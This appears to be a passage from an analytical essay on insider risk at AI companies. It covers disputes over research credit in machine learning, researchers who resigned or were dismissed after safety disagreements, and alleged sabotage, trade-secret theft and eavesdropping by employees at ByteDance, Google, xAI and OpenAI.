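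Researchers could test this directly in an ordinary laboratory. They could underpay some students and pay others fairly, then have a stranger either praise their work or agree that the pay was an insult. The stranger would then ask for an answer sheet that the students had promised to keep private. The researchers would check whether sympathy, but not praise, got more of the underpaid students than the fairly paid ones to hand it over.

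## Credit and status disputes in machine learning research

Experimenters create slights deliberately, by underpaying participants or leaving them out of a ball game. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing behind today's AI systems, can feel slighted even when no one intends it, because far more people help build a successful system than can get much credit for it.

### How the field assigns credit

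Credit in machine learning depends mostly on papers, and especially on the author list. By convention, the first author is whoever did most of the work, and the last is the senior researcher who led the group. Readers tend to assume the people in between did less, although one of them may have written the code that everything else relies on.

Authors who cannot fairly be ranked may add a note saying that they contributed equally, but readers often ignore it. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A footnote says that the eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. Analytics India Magazine still calls Ashish Vaswani, who is listed first, the lead author.

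Biomedical journals have the same problem. Casadevall and Schloss (2019), in *Explaining Order among Those Who Share Positions in the Author Byline*, warn that promotion committees may give less credit to the second of two authors listed as equal contributors. Broderick and Casadevall (2019), in *Gender inequalities among authors who contributed equally*, examined 2,898 papers with shared first authorship and found that when a man and a woman shared it, the man's name came first more often, though the gap narrowed over time.

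Large projects spread credit more thinly. The technical report on a new AI model can name hundreds of contributors, and a future employer learns little from seeing someone listed two-hundredth. Very few contributors win prizes. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites a count of 29 authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of them, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Conference prizes are also rare. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepts thousands of papers a year, but AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 outstanding papers* (2023) lists only seven awards, including two for runners-up and one for a ten-year-old paper.

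Citations are more plentiful, since an author can cite as many papers as seem relevant. But people tend to cite the paper their readers already know, which may not be the one that first presented the idea. Researchers get no citations for work that a company keeps secret.

### How often scientists disagree about authorship

The 2021 review *Authorship ethics* cites an online survey by Smith and colleagues in which 46 percent of respondents reported disagreements over whom to name as an author and 38 percent over the order of names. The survey covered about 6,700 researchers worldwide, according to *Engaging the open science framework in quantifying and tracing scientists’ research credits*. A second survey in the review found higher rates, 59 percent for naming and 48 percent for order.

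These rates don't measure resentment. A disagreement may have lasted five minutes and ended well, and people who have had a disagreement are probably more likely to answer such a survey. On the other hand, a junior researcher who silently accepted being left off a paper had no disagreement to report.

Most disputes in the second survey arose because people measured contributions differently. Ruth's case could easily be one of these. She and her colleagues may sincerely disagree about whether running experiments merits authorship. Formal rules don't always settle the matter. According to *Authorship conflicts in academia* (2023), journals generally reserve authorship for people who made a meaningful and substantive contribution to a paper's intellectual content, but Ruth's team could argue at length about whether a year of experiments qualifies. Her grievance would then be reasonable even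 if nobody had behaved badly.

Surveys of credit disputes cover science in general, and none seems to focus on machine learning. *A Systematic Review of Research on the Meaning, Ethics and Practices* (Marušić, Bošnjak and Jerončić, 2011) covers 118 studies of authorship, most of them from biomedicine, health research and the social sciences. Disputes could be worse in machine learning because its teams are large and the rewards enormous, though they could also be less of a problem because engineers' changes to shared code leave a dated record of who did what.

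### Schmidhuber and the history of deep learning

One of the field's longest-running disputes is about who deserves credit for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist based in Switzerland, argues that they received credit that belongs to earlier researchers, including himself. In 2015 he complained that the three "heavily cite each other" but "fail to credit the pioneers of the field", as Analytics India Magazine recounts. He also says he published a form of the transformer more than 30 years ago.

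Hinton mostly avoided the argument but eventually answered on Reddit. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, the method neural networks use to learn from their errors.

Both men could be right. Hinton can't control what journalists and prize committees credit him with, and Schmidhuber can fairly object to what they say even if Hinton never said it. Schmidhuber's claim about transformers is harder to assess because it concerns a simplified version of the mechanism, and even an exact mathematical match wouldn't show that Vaswani's team took anything from him. Much of the quarrel is about whether credit should go to the person who first has an idea or to the people who later make it work, which historical evidence can't settle.

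### Mikolov and word2vec

In 2013, a Google team led by Tomas Mikolov published word2vec, a method of representing words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. Reviewers at one conference rejected the work that year with ratings of "strong reject", according to CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*. Ten years later, a word2vec paper won the test-of-time award at NeurIPS. By then it had more than 40,000 citations, according to CIIRC, Mikolov's institute in Prague.

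Mikolov used the occasion to complain about GloVe, a similar method that Stanford researchers published in 2014, saying that they had "copied many tricks" from his. Richard Socher, one of three researchers who wrote the GloVe paper, congratulated him on the award but found the complaint puzzling, since the paper cited him seven times. Socher added that researchers often have the same idea independently, and that he had once been excited to invent a type of neural network, then found that others had published it in the 1980s. In 2024 GloVe won its own test-of-time award from the ACL, the main professional association for research on language and computing (ACL, 2024).

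GloVe acknowledges word2vec in seven citations, but those citations don't show that it credited every detail it took. Mikolov complained after the field had given him about as much recognition as it could, so a prize evidently doesn't settle a specific complaint about who copied what.

### The Google chip-design dispute

A dispute at Google was about whether a celebrated result deserved its credit. In April 2020 Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and colleagues released a paper on arranging the components of a computer chip by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. *Nature* published a version in 2021, and Google now calls the method AlphaChip.

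Satrajit Chatterjee managed a Google team that compared the AlphaChip method with existing tools. In his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), filed in a lawsuit against Google, he alleges that his team got mixed results and found commercial tools competitive. He also alleges that the AlphaChip researchers tuned their method for each chip but ran the commercial tools on default settings, and that Google's claims could mislead a company with which it was discussing a $120 million cloud-computing deal. He says Google fired him after he said he would take his concerns to the chief executive and the board.

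Google told Reuters that it had refused to publish a critical paper, which Chatterjee had helped drive, because the paper did not meet its standards. Goldie said Chatterjee had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied this, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Faces Internal Battle Over Research on AI to Speed Chip Design* reports.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) say that an independent committee at Google found that the critical paper's data did not support its conclusions. They also say that another Google team had reproduced their results, and that a whistleblower admitted to a company investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence. *Nature* reviewed the work a second time, concluded that little needed correcting, and published an addendum in September 2024.

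The argument continued. An outside expert had already withdrawn a *Nature* commentary praising the work, Data Center Dynamics reports. Igor Markov, a prominent critic, maintains that Google has not answered the main objections, though Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov works for a company whose software competes with AlphaChip. Specialists told Communications of the ACM that the wider community still could not verify Google's claims.

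In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to throw out Chatterjee's claims of retaliation and wrongful dismissal, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). The ruling means only that he would have a case if his allegations were true.

Both sides had grounds to feel wronged. According to Chatterjee, Google punished him for honest science, and according to Goldie, a colleague spent years attacking the best work she and Mirhoseini had done. No verdict could have pleased everyone, so it mattered whether both sides trusted the people who reached it. Google's internal committee had a harder time earning that trust because Jeff Dean, a co-author of the disputed paper, ran the company's research division at the time.

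### Unpublished work and unequal pay

Company researchers have recently lost some of their freedom to publish. The Next Web's *New rules at Google DeepMind could slow down the pace of AI* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that researchers often had to convince several colleagues to let a paper be published, and that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and wanted its teams to keep contributing to the wider field.

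The field moves fast enough that a rival may publish the same idea during a six-month delay, and the delayed paper will then look like an imitation. The change also fits the CERT model's account of unmet expectations. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

It's unclear how much resentment the publication rules caused. Nolan cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder notes that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But staff also blamed cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about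 to go public. Of those who left in the latest year, 25 percent went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. Both companies also keep their most valuable methods secret, so secrecy was presumably not the main reason these people left.

Secrecy could make flattery more effective. A handler's private admiration is a poor substitute for public credit, but when a company keeps a researcher's work secret, only a few colleagues can admire it, and an outsider who understands it and wants to hear more becomes much more appealing. Nobody seems to have tested this. Weapons laboratories have kept much of their research secret for decades, yet very few of their scientists are known to have spied.

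Pay has become very unequal too. Nolan compares the salaries on offer to those of professional athletes, with shares on top that can make early employees billionaires. Most people at these companies will never get such an offer but can read about those who do. In the cheating experiment that CBIA describes, the low-paid group cheated more because they knew about the higher rate. If researchers, like Tolkachev, see pay as a measure of how much their work matters, a colleague's huge offer may hurt even someone who is already rich.

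Pay gaps between colleagues are a plausible source of resentment, but there is little direct evidence of it. The DeepMind staff in Nolan's article describe money as a reason people leave, but none of them complains about a better-paid colleague. A good researcher who feels underpaid in this market can ask a competitor for more.

### Results signed by a company or a model

AI systems now produce research results, which raises the question of who should be listed as their author. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that four physicists published a paper in February 2026 with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, whom they listed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. In May, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) treated OpenAI itself as the author of a mathematical result for which the company had used an internal model.

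Either practice leaves out the employees who built the model. This might cause less bitterness than expected, because much of the pain of an author list comes from comparing one's place with a colleague's, and a paper signed only "OpenAI" has no order of names to compare. Listing Weil could have been more awkward, since one person's name stood for the work of many people.

Mathematicians have objected more loudly. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for humans. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, calls this a political position rather than a deduction from the definition of an author. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that a technology company cannot answer these questions alone. The blog Computational Complexity suggests a compromise in which the company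 is an author while its model is private, but the model counts as a tool once the public can use it.

Other complaints are about whose ideas the models use. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and some experts accused it of research misconduct (Howlett, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). In September it announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge said their own related work, developed partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, may have influenced the result without acknowledgement (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*).

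The economist Dean Baker sympathises with them but admits he cannot tell whether the charge is true. Baker (2026) argues in *AI Didn’t Steal the Mathematician’s Work, Sam Altman Did* that scientists share unfinished work because they trust colleagues to credit it, and that they will share less if a company can use it without giving credit. Outsiders cannot easily check what a private model had access to, so suspicions like this one may persist even where they are wrong.

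These disputes will probably become more common. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics papers disclosing AI use rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August. But most of the mathematicians who feel wronged have no access to an AI company's secrets. Their complaints may damage the companies' reputations without indicating whether staff are loyal.

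### Complaints in public and in private

Grievances over credit are common in science, and well-informed people still disagree about the merits of some in machine learning, so an employer would be wrong to attribute them all to vanity.

None of this evidence connects credit disputes with espionage. If authorship disputes strongly pushed people towards betrayal, there should be many more known spies among the thousands of scientists who report such disputes, even if most spies are never caught. None of the engineers and scientists discussed earlier is known to have begun spying over authorship. The closest case is Vetrov, whose superiors ignored his report.

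The people in these disputes mostly argued publicly, which makes sense because passing secrets to a foreign government can't get someone credited on a paper. Schmidhuber published his complaints, Hinton answered on Reddit, and Chatterjee went to his managers and then to court. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised the AI companies in an open letter.

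A dispute becomes well known only if someone argues in public, and the people who do so tend to be senior enough to be listened to. The surveys in *Authorship ethics* suggest that researchers early in their careers are rarely involved in authorship disagreements. Some may have nothing to complain about, but others probably stay quiet because they need a reference from the person who left them off the paper.

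## Lost arguments and bitter departures at AI companies

Staff at AI companies argue about safety and strategy as well as credit. When managers overrule someone on safety, that person may feel slighted and also afraid of what the company will do next. Many have explained themselves publicly, so we know how at least some of them responded to their grievance.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain first. Complaints carry more weight if managers know the critic could leave. But if leaving is very easy, many people go without arguing, and those who care most about quality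 tend to go first.

Espionage is neither exit nor voice, because a spy inside a company stays in the job and has good reason not to complain. From the outside, this looks like loyalty. Open protest is poor cover for spying because it attracts attention, although someone could in principle protest first and deal secretly with a foreign state later.

### OpenAI in 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed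 that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team, and by the end of the month Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar work.

Sutskever left the same week and soon co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, links his departure to disputes over safety after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In his own farewell message, Sutskever was friendly and mentioned no dispute.

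Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is especially relevant because his argument with OpenAI was about espionage. By his account, he wrote a memo saying that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights and most important methods, and he shared it with some board members after a serious security incident. He says he then received a formal warning, and that a personnel manager called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says this was for leaking, because he had sent a planning document on safety to three outside researchers for comment. He maintains that this was normal practice and that he had removed anything sensitive.

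OpenAI says that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and it disagrees with his description of its security. OpenAI could sincerely have dismissed him over the document, and he could still be right that managers would have overlooked it in someone who had not annoyed them. He then made his argument publicly in a long essay urging AI companies to guard their secrets much more closely against China. He also started an investment firm.

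In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. They also could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, had not known about the terms, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

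In June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that staff who criticised openly should still protect trade secrets, which a foreign intelligence service would want most.

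### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes until September 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Its founders had quit OpenAI to start it in 2021 (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026), and it presented itself as the more careful company.

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. On 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned because both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

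Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they had to build advanced AI first. He thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He said the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to paddo (2026) in a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob*.

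Coxon also gave up money. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay for six before their equity vests. He left with none, while the company was preparing for a stock market listing that Nolan reported could value it at close to $2 trillion. Other researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and presumably kept their shares, Mills notes. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, so he did not give up his whole stake in the industry. (The length of his stay is disputed. One report says he joined in July, which would make it about two months.)

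In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He objected to the company's strategy rather than to any misconduct he had witnessed. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

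Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but not the remedy, because Amodei's plan for slower progress did not involve halting training.

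Hubinger and Coxon judged the risk similarly, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon resigned. Senior colleagues publicly took Coxon seriously within a day, so he does not fit the picture of an employee nobody would listen to. However, their agreement came after he had resigned, and the size of his audience may have influenced it. His first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post and about one million for the one Mrinank Sharma wrote when he left Anthropic in February 2026.

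Some people were suspicious of how well prepared this was, because Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* adds that he was considering going into independent commentary or auditing AI companies. He clearly wanted people to hear the warning. This is not evidence that he wanted personal admiration, though public attention can satisfy both wishes.

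### A disputed dismissal in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October they denied in an open letter that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They said the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI until the week before.

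Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers fired by OpenAI believe the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI replied that, after an investigation, it had dismissed them for a "significant breach of trust", not for raising concerns.

Much depends on what OpenAI's rules and everyday practice allowed staff to share. Safety researchers often need outside experts to check their work, and contact that a researcher considers ordinary collaboration may look like a leak to the security team. Aschenbrenner's dismissal centered on a very similar disagreement.

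The same pattern appears in an internal dispute at OpenAI. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI says it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In each of these cases, the company cites the employee's conduct, while the employee or the press points to an earlier dispute. Outsiders cannot determine the real reason without seeing the evidence.

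In the factories Greenberg studied, fully explaining a pay cut seemed to reduce both theft and resignations. But an employer investigating a leak may be unable to say much about why it dismissed someone without revealing more secrets, so staff judge the dismissal on partial information. If they conclude that criticism is dangerous, they may leave or keep quiet, and either way the company learns less about its own problems.

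### Where the grievances went

Some people filed lawsuits, including Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, who sued in California in June 2026. He alleges that the company's leaders targeted him because he tried to put safety limits on its chatbot, Grok, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

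In July 2024 whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to the authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected staff's right to make such reports.

A rival employer can also restore someone's standing quickly. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph. Murati reportedly told staff that the reason was "unethical conduct" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately rehired him. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, said that Zoph had told Murati he was thinking of leaving before she fired him, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns (The Decoder, *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines*).

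| Outlet | Example | What it can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Coxon's posts; the open letter by Wang, Korbak and Balesni | An audience and pressure on the company |
| Regulator | The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI | An official investigation, sometimes without giving one's name |
| Court | Kim's lawsuit against xAI | A ruling on the dismissal, and perhaps damages |
| Rival employer | Leike's move to Anthropic | Similar work under different managers |
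| New company | Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI | Control over strategy |

Staff can also protest without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, or more than 1,300 by Nolan's count, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so this was not a revolt against management.

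A foreign intelligence service could offer hardly any of this. It cannot vindicate someone publicly or change an American company's policy. A person who objects to a reckless race would also have a reason not to help another country catch up, since that would probably intensify the race.

The table leaves out anyone who lost an argument and then accepted the decision, or found a new job without explaining why.

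### Conscience and injured pride

People who resign over principle can sound as angry as people who resign over a personal slight. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would still object if the company had promoted and praised them but kept its policy. If so, the objection is probably one of conscience rather than injured pride.

By this test, Coxon's objection seems to be a matter of conscience. He wanted limits on the whole industry, which he could not have gotten through a promotion, and in his Axios interview he did not complain about how Anthropic had treated him. Leike's case is a little harder to classify. A manager might have taken his complaint about computing power as a bid for status, but his team also needed that computing power for its safety research.

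The money people were willing to lose is also useful evidence. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he expected to lose a lot of money by refusing, so his objection was more than a passing annoyance. This doesn't entirely rule out pride, because some people will give up a great deal of money to be proved right.

The two motives can also follow one another. By his own account, Aschenbrenner first worried about theft by foreign states and then felt that managers had punished him for raising the concern. A dispute over principle may become personal when the employer issues a warning or opens an investigation. Shaw and Sellers would treat a clumsy warning or investigation as a risk in itself.

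Flattery is less likely to work on an employee who objects to their company's conduct out of conscience. Someone who thinks their company is endangering the world may be unmoved by compliments but willing to listen to an appeal to principle. If a foreign service recruited an AI researcher through such an appeal, the case would belong under ideology in the MICE list, not ego.

### Open disclosure and secret dealing

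Scientists with similar worries have acted very differently. During the Second World War, Theodore Hall, a young physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, feared an American monopoly on the atomic bomb and secretly gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, another physicist there, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

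According to Rotblat, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and Rotblat had to refute it. Hall stayed at the laboratory. Two cases cannot show how common either response is, but they are a good reason not to treat a resignation as a sign of disloyalty.

Someone who speaks openly lets everybody judge the claim and gives the employer a chance to answer it or go to court, while a spy secretly gives information to one government. The information they disclose usually differs too. Coxon described what people in the industry believe about its risks and acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets. A foreign intelligence service would have gained far more from a description of how Anthropic trains its models.

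Confidential contact with a journalist or a safety organisation lies between these two. It may break an employment contract, and whistleblower laws protect only some of these disclosures. But it is not espionage for a foreign state, and a company that treats it as such may punish people who were trying to make its products safer.

No public evidence connects Coxon, Leike, Aschenbrenner or any of the other AI company staff named here with a foreign intelligence service.

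### Exposure after leaving

Some people might still be easier to approach after a bitter departure. Former researchers take what they remember with them, but they lose the colleagues who might have noticed a suspiciously generous new friend, and they may no longer feel able to ask the company's security staff for advice. Strangers such as journalists, investors, conference organisers and consultants get in touch, and nearly all of them are what they claim to be. An intelligence officer posing as one would be hard to spot among so many sincere people offering sympathy.

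Foreign services want this knowledge. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Coxon has said he is 90 percent sure that there are Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). But both warnings are about the companies, not about people who have left. Someone without a working account can no longer copy model weights, and much of what they remember will soon be out of date because the field moves so quickly.

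People who speak openly also already have an audience. A stranger's private admiration would add very little for someone who has had 169 million views and a public endorsement from a senior colleague. Journalists follow such people closely, which makes secret meetings risky for an intelligence service. Many of them have new colleagues who share their views, so they are less isolated than the argument assumes.

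This reply is persuasive about someone like Coxon but weaker about people whose complaints are private. Reporters want to hear from people who say AI could kill everyone, and are much less interested in an engineer like Ruth, whose name is missing from a paper. If a stranger's sympathy makes a difference to anyone, that person is more likely to have a personal slight and no audience than to be a well-known critic.

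## Insider cases at AI companies and what is known of motive

A few AI company employees, unlike the critics in those disputes, face accusations of sabotage, theft or eavesdropping. Four of their cases are publicly known in some detail.

| Case | Legal position | Grievance on record | Foreign government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern | Employer's accusation and civil suit | Reported anger over computing resources | None reported |
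| Linwei Ding, Google | Convicted in January 2026 | None | Jury found that he meant to benefit China; no handler described |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Civil suit | None | None alleged |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | One criminal charge, trial pending | None | Alleged job offer from a Saudi royal; no allegation that Saudi Arabia directed him |

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for deliberately interfering with the training of a model. It said he had disrupted only a research project, and that online rumours of 8,000 affected chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. In November it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. He reportedly denied the sabotage and blamed someone else.

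Chinese press reports said that he resented how his team allocated computing resources. This matters a great deal to AI researchers, who need chips to run the experiments they publish. Even if the reports are right, revenge is only one possible motive. Colleagues draw on the same supply of chips, so stopping their training runs might also have freed some for his own work.

That December, a paper on image generation won a best paper award at NeurIPS. The intern was its first author, and ByteDance staff were among his co-authors. If he did sabotage the project, he did so while producing work that would soon win the award, so a lack of talent or prospects can't have been the reason.

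The alleged conduct resembles the sabotage cases behind the CERT model. It shows that a quarrel over resources might lead someone at an AI company to do damage, but we can infer very little from it about whether such a person would work for a foreign state.

### Linwei Ding

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. To convict him of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, not only his own business.

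The files described the chips and software that let Google link thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training AI models. For about a year, starting in May 2022, Ding copied text from the files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account.

In June 2022 the head of a Beijing start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. By the following year Ding had founded his own company in China, and he told potential investors that it could copy and improve on Google's system. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. His uploads began a few weeks before the first recorded job offer, so the offer can't explain why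 he started unless he had already discussed it with someone.

Neither Ding's indictment nor the Justice Department's account of the verdict mentions a missed promotion, stolen credit or a quarrel with Google. Money and ambition seem to explain the case well enough. Ding may also have wanted recognition, since a chief executive's title and a place in a talent programme carry prestige. But he applied for the programme himself, and the published accounts describe no intelligence officer who flattered him into stealing.

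No grievance came up at Ding's trial, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that he had none. Prosecutors had to prove theft and an intent to benefit China, and evidence of a grievance would not have helped them prove either. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't really secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. That defense gave him no reason to tell the jury that Google had treated him badly.

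### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. It alleges that he copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI, and that he renamed files and deleted records to hide this. By xAI's account, he admitted taking files when he met its lawyers. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the position while a case continues and does not decide whether the accusations are true.

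Li had sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at one of the world's leading AI companies, so he did not need a stranger's recognition to know he was valued. He could still have been resentful, but xAI's suit does not allege that, and it does not mention a foreign government. If the allegations are true, he took the files for an ordinary career move, as Dejan Karabasevic did when he left AMSC for its Chinese customer.

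### The recording device at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October 2026. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company dismissed him after the arrest. He faces a single charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He is presumed innocent, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

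According to the complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings. Security cameras showed him near the room on several dates before staff found the device.

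Prosecutors have since said that Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The newspaper also published a still from security footage dated 5 October, five days after OpenAI learned of the device. It shows a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones.

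Prosecutors also say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) attributes this to CNBC. If prosecutors have dated the files correctly, the recorder installed around 28 September can't have made the recordings from before then.

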